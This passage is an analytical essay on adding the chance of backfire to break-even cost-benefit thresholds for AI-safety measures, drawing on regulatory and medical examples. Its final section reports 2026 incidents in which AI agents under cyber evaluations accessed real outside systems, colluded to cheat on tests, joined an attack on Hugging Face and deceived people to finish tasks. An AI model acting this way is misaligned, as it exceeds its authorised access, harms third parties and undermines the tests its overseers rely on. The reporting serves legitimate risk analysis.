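# Including the probability of backfire in break-even calculations for AI interventions

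## The break-even calculation and its efficacy figure

Break-even analysis helps decide whether a measure is worth its cost when nobody can estimate its benefit. The analyst calculates how large the benefit would have to be to match the cost, then judges whether a benefit of that size is plausible. Regulators in the United States use the method for rules against terrorism, railway accidents and financial crises. In work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), analysts usually calculate how likely a catastrophe must be for a costly measure against it to be worth taking. This threshold depends heavily on how much of the risk the measure removes, which most analysts assume is zero or more. But a measure can also raise the risk, for instance by shifting AI development toward less careful developers, and an analyst who ignores that possibility will tend to set the threshold too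 low.

### How regulators use the method

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal rulemaking, describes the method in Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on cost-benefit analysis. When an agency cannot put a money value on all of a rule's important effects, OMB advises it to calculate how small the unmeasured benefits could be, or how large the unmeasured costs, before the rule's net benefit falls to zero. That text dates from 2003. OMB replaced it in 2023 and reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

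*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) argues that agencies should rely on the method whenever they cannot quantify a benefit. Cass Sunstein is a legal scholar who, from 2009 to 2012, ran the White House office that reviews regulations. In one real case from the article's appendix, the Department of Homeland Security proposed restricting the sale of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser in the bomb that destroyed the Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City. The department put the cost of that attack at about $1.35 billion and the cost of the rule at $95.5 million a year. It divided the first figure by the second and concluded that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one such attack every 14.1 years.

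A threshold like that is little help by itself, since someone still has to judge whether the rule will prevent an attack every 14 years. Sunstein offers three ways to constrain that judgment. The best, when an agency can do it, is to set a lower or upper bound on the missing benefit. *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Sunstein 2015) gives the example of a rule that costs $500 million and saves somewhere between 60 and 250 lives a year. US agencies then valued a "statistical life" at about $9 million, a figure they scale up from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Saving 60 lives is therefore worth $540 million, so the rule passes even at the bottom of the range.

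Where no bound is available, the agency can compare the unknown benefit with harms that already have a monetary value. If preventing a statistical death is worth $9 million, preventing a nonfatal injury should be worth less. If comparisons also fail, the agency can still offer what Sunstein calls a conditional justification, which states the conditions under which the benefits would cover the cost and what the agency would need to know to tell whether those conditions hold. This may not settle the decision, but it lets others criticize the assumptions and lets officials revisit them when better information comes in.

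His main example is the rear-view camera. In 2014 the Department of Transportation issued a rule requiring cameras in all new vehicles sold after 2018, to stop drivers from reversing over people they cannot see, many of them small children. It expected the rule to cost between $546 million and $620 million, but could put a dollar value on only $265 million to $396 million in benefits. That left a gap of roughly $200 million. The department went ahead anyway, citing benefits it had not priced: the youth of the victims, the anguish of parents who kill their own child, and easier parking.

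Sunstein tried to put dollar values on some of these. Valuing a young child's life at $18 million, double the usual figure, adds $45 million to the benefits. For easier driving, he took $30 per car as a reasonable minimum. The draft of the article multiplies this by 60,000 cars and gets $180 million, but the correct product is $1.8 million. A total of $180 million would require six million cars. An advantage of the method is that the calculation is short enough for a reader to catch the error.

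Later evidence was more favorable to the cameras. At the proposal stage, in 2010, the highway safety agency calculated that the unpriced benefits would need to be worth $65 to $79 per vehicle. Sunstein (2019), in *Rear Visibility and Some Problems for Economic Analysis*, reported a survey in which about 56 percent of consumers would demand at least $300 off to buy a car without a camera, and fewer than 6 percent would accept $50 or less. Answers about hypothetical purchases should be discounted somewhat, but most respondents gave amounts several times the agency's threshold.

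Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Breaking Bad?* (2014) that Sunstein asks too much of break-even analysis. He accepts that a break-even figure can help a decision-maker, but he objects to using it as the controlling test in nearly every case where uncertainty prevents a full calculation, which goes beyond OMB's own guidance. Agencies turn to break-even analysis because they cannot make a reliable best estimate, and Farber doubts that the same officials can reliably estimate the highest and lowest plausible values. They are especially likely to ignore the tail, the small chance of a harm far larger than the expected one. If a harm will probably fall below the break-even point but might far exceed it, an official who checks only the likelier outcome will get the decision wrong.

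Farber also objects to the comparisons. The $9 million figure comes from the extra wages that workers demand for risky jobs, and he sees no reason why it should bound the value of clean water or of a sea otter. He also argues that a break-even threshold encourages officials to treat the choice as yes or no. The Department of Justice calculated that its standards against prison rape would break even if they spared 1,671 victims a year, under 1 percent of the total. Commentators urged it to adopt stricter standards because these passed so easily, but it declined. Farber thinks the yes-or-no framing made it easier to refuse. Finally, he worries that the method allows officials to be less candid, because it can make a decision based on political philosophy look like a matter of arithmetic.

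Neither side of this exchange has much data. Farber points out that Sunstein cites no study in which break-even analysis led to better decisions, and he calls his own objections preliminary. But the objection about bounds is especially strong for catastrophes that have never happened, because there are no past cases to correct a bad guess. Sunstein allows that for some financial regulations no form of break-even analysis may be realistic. For AI risk, a break-even probability is therefore best compared with separate estimates of the risk. An estimate above the break-even probability is one consideration in favour of a measure, but the inputs need as much scrutiny as the result.

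### The threshold for a catastrophe

Sunstein applies the method to a financial meltdown, and the calculation carries over directly to AI interventions. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion and a meltdown would cost $150 billion. The rule breaks even if it lowers the probability of a meltdown by 1 in 75, which is the cost divided by the loss. If a meltdown would cost only $20 billion, the rule must lower the probability by 1 in 10.

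These are absolute reductions in probability. To turn them into a threshold for the risk itself, the analyst needs to know what share of the risk the measure removes. Four quantities enter the calculation:

- The baseline risk, p, is the probability of catastrophe if nobody undertakes the intervention.
- The loss, L, is the money value of the damage if the catastrophe happens.
- The cost, C, is what the intervention costs, whether or not it works.
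- The efficacy, e, is the fraction of the baseline risk that the intervention removes. An efficacy of 25 percent brings a 4 percent risk down to 3 percent.

The comparison runs on expected value, the average of the possible outcomes with each one weighted by its probability. Without the intervention, the expected loss is pL. With it, society pays C and faces a smaller risk, p(1 − e), so the expected total is C + p(1 − e)L. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the expected net benefit:

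epL − C

The intervention breaks even when this equals zero. Solving for p gives the break-even probability, p*:

p* = C / (eL)

If the baseline risk is above p*, the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The formula is deliberately simple. It treats the cost as certain, counts every dollar of loss equally, ignores the delay between spending and benefit, and assumes the intervention affects only this one risk.

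Suppose a programme against AI catastrophe costs $10 billion and removes 0.1 percent of the risk, and the catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion. Then eL, the efficacy multiplied by the loss, is $1 trillion, and the break-even probability p* is $10 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 1 percent. On these numbers, anyone who puts the baseline risk above 1 percent should favour the programme.

The loss figure is a round number, but a plausible one. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They count only American deaths and value each at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range. On those assumptions, a catastrophe that was certain to happen would cost about $1,300 trillion, or roughly $650 trillion after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years.

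Because e sits in the denominator, the threshold moves in inverse proportion to it. Halving the efficacy doubles the threshold.

| Efficacy (e) | Break-even probability (p*) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 100% |

Below the last row, the programme cannot pay for itself even if catastrophe is certain. In every row, the programme at its threshold must cut the probability of catastrophe by C/L, which here is 1 in 100,000, or a tenth of a basis point (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). Much of the appeal of spending on catastrophic risk comes from how small this required reduction is. But it is also far too small to observe, so no one could run the programme and then check whether the risk had fallen or risen by that amount.

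### Size and direction

When analysts use a positive value of e, they assume that the intervention lowers the risk by a particular amount. They usually argue for the amount but take for granted that the intervention lowers the risk at all.

In a careful analysis, Shulman and Thornley propose that the US government spend up to $400 billion over a decade on measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect this to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They put the risk for the decade at about 1.85 percent, so the measures would have an efficacy of around 5 percent. They value the reduction at $646 billion or more, well above the cost. To support the 0.1-point figure, they ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000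 of them.

That bar does seem low, but it counts only the worlds in which the measures prevent a catastrophe. The net change in risk also depends on the worlds in which they cause one. If they caused a catastrophe in one of every 2,000 worlds, the net reduction would be 0.05 percentage points, worth $323 billion, and the programme would no longer cover its cost. With the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley consider the better estimate, the programme would still easily cover its cost after the same subtraction. They mention in a note that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures, but their calculation doesn't include this disagreement. More elaborate calculations, including the economist Charles Jones's model of spending on AI risk, also need an effectiveness figure.

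The usual safeguard is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies an uncertain input to see how the result changes. Varying e between 0 and 1 is a sensible way to test the size of the effect, but it cannot test the direction, because every value in that range describes an intervention that helps or does nothing. As e approaches zero, the threshold rises without limit, and the worst conclusion the analyst can reach is that the money was wasted.

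Regulators inherited this habit from problems where it did little harm. Sunstein observes that agencies may know the direction of an effect without knowing its magnitude. That was a reasonable assumption for cameras, since a driver might misread the screen, but it is hard to believe that cameras would make drivers hit more children overall. The thresholds in his appendix are all numbers of attacks, injuries and illnesses prevented. The method doesn't require this. OMB's question about how large the unmeasured costs could be would cover a rule that caused attacks or injuries, but Sunstein concentrates on benefits because agencies have trouble quantifying them far more often than costs.

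People call a policy "worse than doing nothing" whether it costs too much, has no effect, or makes the problem worse, so these cases are easy to confuse. Sunstein uses nearly those words for all three devices that the highway agency considered, because the priced costs of each exceeded its priced benefits. The cameras would have saved lives at a high price and extra mirrors would have done almost nothing, but neither would have increased the number of accidents. Fuel economy standards, however, could in principle backfire. They make driving cheaper, which leads people to drive more, and Sunstein lists this among the effects that agencies must estimate. If the extra driving used only part of the fuel saved, the benefit would just be smaller, but if it used more than the standard saved, fuel consumption would rise, and no adjustment to the size of the benefit would capture that.

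The three cases give different results for the $10 billion programme. The table shows its expected net benefit, in billions of dollars, at a low and a high baseline risk, and at the high risk if the programme were free.

| Effect on the risk | At p = 0.5% | At p = 5% | At p = 5%, if free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 0.1% of it | −5 | +40 | +50 |
| None | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Adds 0.1% to it | −15 | −60 | −50 |

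All three programmes lose money at a baseline risk of 0.5 percent, but they differ in what could make them worthwhile. The helpful programme is too expensive at that risk, but it would be worth funding if the price were low enough or the baseline risk turned out to be high enough. A lower price would only reduce the loss from the useless programme. The harmful programme would be a bad idea even if it were free, and it does more damage when the baseline risk is higher, so evidence of a high baseline risk, which normally strengthens the case for acting, weakens the case for this programme.

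## Replacing the efficacy figure with an effect that can be negative

To allow for harm, the analyst replaces the fixed efficacy e with a signed effect s, which is also a fraction of the baseline risk but can be positive, zero or negative. An effect of −0.1 percent raises the baseline risk by a thousandth. Backfire means that s turns out negative. Nobody knows s in advance, so the analyst gives a probability to each value it might take.

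For any one value of s, the risk after the intervention is p(1 − s) and the net benefit is spL − C, just as before. Averaging over the possible values, the intervention is worth its cost when

p · E[s] · L > C

where E[s] is the mean of s. The break-even probability is then C / (E[s] · L), provided that E[s] is positive. If the mean is zero or negative, the left side can never exceed a positive cost, and no baseline risk is high enough to justify the measure.

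Estimating the three quantities separately and then multiplying them works only if they are independent. Suppose AI developers are equally likely to be cooperating or racing. If they are cooperating, the baseline risk is 1 percent and a measure removes 0.3 percent of that risk. If they are racing, the baseline risk is 9 percent and the measure adds 0.1 percent to that risk. The average baseline risk is 5 percent and the average effect is a 0.1 percent reduction, so with a loss of $1,000 trillion the measure seems to be worth $50 billion before costs. But it saves $30 billion if developers are cooperating and does $90 billion of damage if they are racing, an average loss of $30 billion.

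Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares philanthropic causes, warns of the same problem in its *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* (2023), a software tool that draws each input independently. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would spread quickly through space and so have more to lose, the expected value of work on extinction risk might be massively negative. When two inputs are probably correlated, it is safer to calculate the net benefit in each situation and then average the results.

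### Help, no effect or harm

The simplest useful distribution has three outcomes. The intervention has some effect with probability q. Given that it has one, the effect is harmful with probability π, the backfire probability, and helpful with probability 1 − π. A helpful effect removes a fraction h of the baseline risk. A harmful effect adds rh, where r is the relative harm, the size of the harmful effect divided by the size of the helpful one. The mean is

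E[s] = q[(1 − π)h − πrh] = qh[1 − π(1 + r)]

An analyst who ignores backfire treats every effect as helpful and uses an efficacy of e = qh. The true mean is that figure multiplied by 1 − π(1 + r), the net factor, which is the share of the assumed benefit that remains after backfire. The corrected threshold is therefore the old one divided by the net factor:

corrected p* = C / (eL[1 − π(1 + r)])

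The term is 1 + r rather than r because a backfire removes the help that the calculation assumed and also does harm. The chance of no effect at all makes the measure less effective, but it drops out of the net factor because it reduces help and harm in the same proportion.

The $10 billion programme had an assumed efficacy of 0.1 percent and a threshold of 1 percent. If a backfire does as much harm as a success does good (r = 1), the threshold changes as follows.

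| Backfire probability (π) | Net factor | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.25% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | none |

Increasing the backfire probability π from 0 to 0.1 raises the threshold by a quarter of a percentage point, while increasing it from 0.4 to 0.45 raises the threshold by five percentage points. Each extra point of π reduces the net factor by the same amount, but that amount is a larger share of the factor when the factor is small. When the factor falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the benefit halves and the threshold doubles, and the same happens when it falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

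The threshold disappears when the net factor falls to zero, at π = 1/(1 + r), because the expected harm then cancels the whole expected benefit. This happens at a backfire probability of 50 percent if a backfire is as large as a success, 67 percent if it is half as large, 33 percent if it is twice as large, and 10 percent if it is nine times as large. The measure lowers the risk on average only if the odds of helping, (1 − π)/π, are greater than r. A measure that costs money stops breaking even at a slightly lower backfire probability. For the $10 billion programme, the threshold reaches 100 percent at π = 0.495.

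Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities used the same inputs in a 2023 model of twelve hypothetical projects against existential risk, each costing $100 million. Two of them differ only in the chance that an effect is good, which is 90 percent for one and 55 percent for the other. Relative harm runs from 0.1 to 0.6 in both. At the midpoint of 0.35, the net factors are 0.87 and 0.39, so the riskier project should achieve about 45 percent as much as the safer one. Duffy estimates that the riskier project removes 1.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars and the safer one 3.2, a ratio of 47 percent, so the formula comes close to the full model.

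Duffy assumes that a backfire is never larger than a success, and she lists this among the assumptions that favour spending on existential risk. Her riskiest projects have a 45 percent chance of backfiring and a relative harm (r) of up to 1, so at least a tenth of the assumed benefit remains. If r were above 1.22, those projects would raise the risk on average.

Hayley Clatterbuck, a philosopher at the same organisation, drew a more general lesson from these results in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). She said that projects with large expected reductions in risk can withstand "a decent chance of backfire", but that for more realistic reductions the chance and consequences of backfire are extremely important. This is right when comparing a project with its cost or with another use of the money. If the $10 billion programme were ten times as effective, its threshold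 would be 0.1 percent without backfire, and a backfire probability of 45 percent would raise it only to 1 percent. But if the harm from backfire increases in proportion to the benefit, a more effective programme cannot turn a negative mean into a positive one. At r = 1 and π = 0.5, the expected effect is zero even if the programme is ten times more powerful.

### Harm that adds a fixed risk

In the calculations above, harm is proportional to the baseline risk. This suits a measure that slightly weakens existing precautions, for example by moving good engineers from safety teams to paperwork. Weaker precautions do little damage if there was little danger to begin with.

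Other measures could create a new way for a catastrophe to happen. One of Clatterbuck's examples is engineering dangerous viruses in laboratories so that vaccines will be ready in advance. The work might prevent a pandemic, but malicious people could also obtain the results, and that danger is no smaller if natural pandemics are rare. This kind of harm is better described as a fixed probability, k, added to the baseline risk.

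If the measure is certain to have some effect, it lowers the risk on average by (1 − π)hp − πk. Setting this equal to C/L and solving for p gives

p* = (C/L + πk) / ((1 − π)h)

For the $10 billion programme, C/L is 0.001 percentage points and h is 0.1 percent. Let k be 0.01 percentage points and π be 0.3. The expected added risk, πk, is then 0.003 percentage points. The numerator is 0.004 percentage points and the denominator is 0.07 percent, so the threshold is 5.7 percent. Money accounts for only a quarter of the numerator, so even if the programme were free, the baseline risk would have to be above 4.3 percent for it to be worthwhile. With proportional harm, there is no such threshold for a free measure, which is worth taking either at every baseline risk or at none.

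The difference is greatest for a measure that is more likely to harm than to help. The next table gives the programme's expected net benefit, in billions of dollars, when the probability of backfire is 60 percent.

| Baseline risk | Proportional harm (r = 1) | Added harm (k = 0.01 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −12 | −66 |
| 5% | −20 | −50 |
| 20% | −50 | +10 |
| 50% | −110 | +130 |

Proportional harm again makes the programme worse as the baseline risk rises. With added harm, the help grows with the baseline risk while the harm stays the same, so the programme breaks even at a baseline risk of 17.5 percent and is a good investment above that. The common argument that the danger from AI is so great that society should accept risky measures against it therefore works for added harm, but fails for proportional harm once π is above 1/(1 + r).

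A single backfire could both weaken existing precautions and create a new danger. The threshold is then (C/L + πk) divided by the product of h and the net factor. At π = 0.3 and r = 1, with k as above, the threshold is 10 percent. The net factor still has to be positive for the intervention to break even at any baseline risk.

Doctors have long worked with added harm, because a drug's side effects often affect patients whether or not they would have developed the disease. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the simplest form of the rule, which is that doctors should treat a patient whose risk without treatment exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of the risk that treatment removes. *Multivariable risk prediction can greatly enhance the statistical power of clinical trial subgroup analysis* has an example with a treatment that halves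 a patient's five-year risk but causes three serious complications a year for every 1,000 people treated. Over five years, that is a 1.5 percent chance of a complication. Dividing by one half gives a threshold of 3 percent, and patients whose risk is below it are better off without the treatment.

The same rule applies to high-dose chemotherapy for germ cell cancer, a harsher treatment examined in *A decision-analytic approach to define poor prognosis patients*. When 2 percent of patients die from the treatment and it removes 30 percent of the risk of dying from the cancer, it is worth giving to patients whose risk is at least 7 percent. If it removes 40 percent of the risk, the threshold is 5 percent.

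According to *Effect Model Law*, Lubsen and Tijssen suggested in 1989, without analysing real data, that a treatment with an average benefit may still harm low-risk patients. A doctor can therefore treat only high-risk patients. A government regulating AI can't select cases this way because there is only one world, so people who disagree about the baseline risk will also disagree about whether the measure does harm on balance.

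### The limits on help and harm

Since a probability must lie between zero and one, an intervention can lower a baseline risk p by at most p and raise it by at most 1 − p. If the baseline risk is 2 percent, an intervention can remove at most 2 percentage points and add at most 98. At 95 percent, these limits are 95 and 5. The signed effect s must therefore lie between −(1 − p)/p and 1. The lower limit is −49 at a baseline risk of 2 percent and about −0.05 at 95 percent.

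These limits matter for drastic measures but hardly affect a programme that changes the risk by a thousandth. Suppose a measure would halve the risk if it worked, and the baseline risk is 80 percent. Because the risk cannot exceed 100 percent, a backfire can add at most 20 points, half of the 40 the measure would remove if it worked. So r is at most 0.5, and the measure lowers the risk on average whenever π is below two-thirds. At a baseline risk of 2 percent, the same measure would remove one point if it worked and could in principle add 98 if it backfired. If its backfires were that bad, a π of just over 1 percent would cancel the benefit.

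This gives pessimists some reason to accept riskier measures than optimists would. But the limits only cap the possible harm. When the baseline risk is low, a disaster is possible but not necessarily likely, and how much weight to give very large, rare harms is a separate problem. The limits also apply only to the probability of catastrophe, not to how bad it would be. Clatterbuck points out that extinction may not be the worst outcome, since people might survive for a very long time in misery under an AI dictatorship. Even someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain could make things worse by making that kind of catastrophe more likely.

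The room for improvement also affects how to read estimates of help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk, experts in that area estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual and again with "pragmatic mitigations". A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a threshold far below the $1,000 trillion loss in the running example. With mitigations, the average estimate fell from 21.5 percent to 12 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and from 16.6 percent to 7 percent for competition between developers.

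Both falls are a little under 10 percentage points, but they amount to 44 percent of the first risk and 58 percent of the second. Saeri and colleagues found the largest absolute falls among the risks that started highest, and they note that this may partly reflect "mathematical headroom", because a higher risk has further to fall. An efficacy figure taken from such a survey should therefore be the fall divided by the baseline, because the fall in percentage points should not be applied to a different baseline risk.

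The assumption that a measure removes a constant fraction of the risk becomes doubtful at very high baselines. Doctors generally assume that a treatment removes the same fraction of every patient's risk, so that high-risk patients gain the most. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, propose a curved relationship in which patients at moderate risk gain the most. Similarly, if a measure cuts the odds of an AI catastrophe, p/(1 − p), by a fixed 0.1 percent, the probability falls by about 0.1 percent of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50 percent and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 100 percent.

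On this assumption, the $10 billion programme is worth funding only if the baseline risk lies between two thresholds, about 1 percent and 99 percent. A net factor of 0.1 narrows the range to between 11 and 89 percent. Below a net factor of 0.04, the programme is not worth funding at any baseline risk. The choice between the two assumptions makes almost no difference when the baseline risk is a few percent. It matters to people who think catastrophe is very likely, because by their estimate a measure that shifts the odds only slightly may reduce the risk too little to justify its price.

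### Effects of any size

A real measure could help or harm by any amount. Suppose the analyst describes s with a normal distribution that has a mean of 0.1 percent and a standard deviation of 0.1 percent. Zero lies one standard deviation below the mean, so the measure has a 16 percent chance of being harmful. Its threshold is still 1 percent, the same as for a measure that is certain to remove 0.1 percent of the risk. If the standard deviation were 0.5 percent, the chance of harm would rise to 42 percent, but the threshold would still be 1 percent because the wider distribution also includes larger successes.

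So the chance of harm does not determine the threshold by itself. An analyst who wants to penalise that chance beyond its effect on expected value needs a different decision rule.

The three-outcome formula gives the same answer if its inputs come from the curve. With the smaller standard deviation, the helpful effects average 0.129 percent and the harmful ones 0.053 percent, so r is 0.41 and the net factor is 0.78. An analyst who counted only the successes would set the threshold at 0.78 percent, and dividing that by the net factor brings it back to 1 percent.

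Cutting the curve off at zero, on the assumption that a failed measure does nothing, biases the estimate upward. The less the analyst knows about the measure, the better it looks, because the cut removes only the bad outcomes. With a standard deviation of 0.1 percent, the bias is small, with the mean rising to 0.108 percent and the threshold falling to 0.92 percent. With a standard deviation of 0.5 percent, the mean rises to 0.25 percent and the threshold falls to 0.4 percent. A distribution that allows only positive values, such as the lognormal, builds in the same bias.

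Rethink Priorities estimates such averages by simulation. In each run, its software picks at random whether the project succeeds, does nothing or backfires, instead of shrinking every result by 30 percent when the project has a 30 percent chance of failing. Both methods should give the same mean, but the simulation also keeps the spread of outcomes, which matters to anyone averse to risk. However, the simulated mean can take a very large number of runs to settle. With 150,000 runs and a long future at stake, the estimated value of existential risk projects swung between positive and negative, and it settled only after billions of runs.

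Simulating the $10 billion programme would raise a similar problem. At a baseline risk of 5 percent, with π = 0.3 and r = 1, the programme would prevent about five catastrophes and cause about two across 150,000 simulated histories. In roughly 9 percent of such simulations, it would cause more catastrophes than it prevented by chance alone. When a formula for the mean is available, it is better than simulation for finding the threshold.

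### Counting backfire only once

The net factor corrects an efficacy figure that leaves backfire out. Applying it to a figure that already averages over backfire subtracts the same harm twice and makes the measure look worse than it is. The right correction therefore depends on what the figure means. The possibilities for the $10 billion programme, with π = 0.3 and r = 1, are as follows.

| What the 0.1% figure covers | Divide the threshold by | Break-even probability |
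|---|---|---|
| The average if every effect helped | 0.4 | 2.5% |
| Successes, with backfires counted as zero | 0.57 | 1.75% |
| Successes, failures and backfires | 1 | 1% |

The divisor in the middle row, 1 − πr/(1 − π), applies when a forecaster has multiplied the chance of success by the size of a success. That product already excludes any benefit in the cases where the measure backfires, so only the harm remains to subtract.

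Clinical researchers face the same choice when they design a trial. *Development and evaluating multimarker models for guiding treatment decisions* gives the example of a trial that counts deaths from any cause. A treatment can prevent some deaths and cause others, and the difference in deaths between the two groups includes both. Researchers need a separate allowance for harm only for consequences that the trial's main outcome leaves out, such as the burden of the treatment.

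The cancer study had to separate deaths caused by treatment from deaths caused by cancer before it could calculate a threshold. Its data came from three groups of patients, whose overall mortality was 40, 34 and 27 percent. *A decision-analytic approach to define poor prognosis patients* first subtracts the treatment deaths, which it puts at 4 percent for high-dose chemotherapy and 3 percent for the standard dose. After an adjustment for longer follow-up, the remaining deaths give a ten-year risk of 43 percent on the standard dose and 28 percent on the high dose, a relative reduction of 35 percent. The 2 percent harm enters the calculation only after these steps. If the treatment deaths had stayed in the mortality figures, the threshold would have counted some of them twice.

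An analyst can also count the same harm in both the risk and the costs. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that when doctors define a disease by the very events that treatment should prevent, those events can enter the calculation both as probabilities and as outcomes. In an AI calculation, an analyst might list "may provoke an arms race" as a cost in dollars and also lower s because an arms race would raise the risk of catastrophe. If the dollar figure includes the catastrophic losses, the analyst should count them in only one of the two places. Other costs of an arms race, such as wasted military spending, can stay in C.

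Expert surveys are often hard to classify. The difference between the two averages in the study by Saeri and colleagues should include any harm that experts expected from the mitigations, since each average is a forecast of the whole risk. But the survey described the mitigations as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", and some experts may have taken that to exclude efforts that backfire. An analyst who uses the fall from 21.5 to 12 percent therefore can't tell which row of the table applies. It would help to ask experts for the risk under a specific policy, and to tell them to include cases where the policy goes badly.

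### Specifying the alternative

The effect of an intervention is the difference between the future with it and the future without it. At most one of these futures will happen, so the analyst has to forecast both. Comparing the risk before and after the intervention does not measure its effect. If the risk rises from 3 to 5 percent after the intervention takes effect, the intervention has still helped if the risk would otherwise have risen to 6 percent.

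The sign of the effect can depend on which alternative an intervention is compared with. Suppose a proposed law would leave the risk at 4.9 percent. If the alternative is no law, with a risk of 5 percent, the proposal removes 2 percent of the baseline risk. But if legislators would otherwise pass a better law next year that brought the risk down to 4.8 percent, the proposal backfires, because it leaves the risk higher than it would have been. The break-even calculation should then use 4.8 percent as the baseline risk and count only the proposal's extra cost over the alternative law.

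The hardest part of the forecast is often predicting what other people would do. Clatterbuck suggests, speculatively, that a pause in AI development might be riskier than work on governance and evaluations, because malicious actors could get ahead during the pause. Whether that counts as backfire depends on where those actors would be without a pause. The pause does much more harm if the paused developers would otherwise have kept a lead and used it carefully than if the malicious actors would have caught up anyway. The effect also depends on who pauses, so "a pause" is too vague to have a single signed effect.

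Funders have a version of this problem. If another foundation would have paid for the same programme, a funder's grant does not change whether the programme happens. The grant's effect is whatever the other foundation does with the money it saves, which could be better or worse than the programme.

Saeri and colleagues kept the mitigation scenario in their survey brief because they worried that details, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the experts on numbers whose practical meaning was unclear. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different packages of policies. The business-as-usual scenario has no additional AI-specific mitigations by governments or organisations, so it is a poor baseline for one country's measure if other countries are going to act as well. Suppose that measure carries a fixed added harm and has a break-even probability of 15 percent.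 It would be worth adopting against the 21.5 percent risk from dangerous capabilities under business as usual, but not if others were going to bring that risk down to 12 percent anyway.

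## Finding and estimating the ways an AI intervention could backfire

The corrected threshold needs a value for the backfire probability (π) and another for the relative harm (r). Few people can guess these well for a measure as a whole. It is easier to list the particular ways in which the measure could raise the risk and to estimate each one. For each route to harm, the analyst should record:

- the route itself, meaning the chain of events that leads from the measure to a higher risk
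- the condition the route needs
- the probability that the condition holds and the harm follows
- the size of the harm, relative to the help the measure would otherwise give
- whether the harm grows with the baseline risk or adds a fixed amount to it
- any other routes that share the same cause

The obvious way for a pause in AI development to backfire, if only some developers join, is that a less careful rival takes the lead. This can happen only if such a rival is close behind. If there is a 50 percent chance that one is, and a 60 percent chance that a close rival would overtake, the probability of backfire by this route is 30 percent. If being overtaken does twice as much harm as a successful pause does good, π is 0.3, r is 2 and the net factor is 0.1, so the break-even probability is ten times what it would be without backfire.

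These numbers are invented, but they show why the condition should have its own entry. If no rival is close, the net factor is 1. If one is close, π is 0.6 and the net factor is −0.8, so no baseline risk could justify the pause. The figure of 0.1 averages these two situations, and an analyst may be able to find out which one applies by checking how far behind the other developers are.

### Safety tests that reached real systems

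The most direct and best-documented way for a safety measure to do harm is for a test of a dangerous capability to affect real systems. To find out whether an AI model could carry out cyberattacks, evaluators ask it to attack a simulated network, often with its normal safeguards off. In 2026, several of these tests reached systems outside the simulation.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated one case involving OpenAI's models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 AI agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

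OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems in six of 141,006 test runs. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions, some on US government websites, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

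These counts don't give a reliable estimate of the backfire probability, π. AISI's rate is about 8 percent of runs and Anthropic's is about 1 in 23,500, but the two organisations were counting different things. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access, while Anthropic's tests should have had none. More importantly, π depends on a testing programme's net effect, and a count of incidents leaves out the tests' benefits. These tests revealed that current models will sometimes deceive and attack real people to finish a task, and both organisations then tightened their controls.

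The incidents show that the route exists and that it requires a capable model with weakened safeguards and a connection to the outside world. They also show how much a single cause can matter. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Most of AISI's 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

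How likely this is to happen again depends on the cause, because an open internet connection is easy to close once someone notices it, but a model's recklessness will carry over to the next test. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's own aims and judgment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both, and named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

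A commenter on the blog post *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* points out that security software often runs with high privileges, which gives attackers a new way in. Systems built to monitor and control AI could create the same vulnerability.

### Rules that displace voluntary effort

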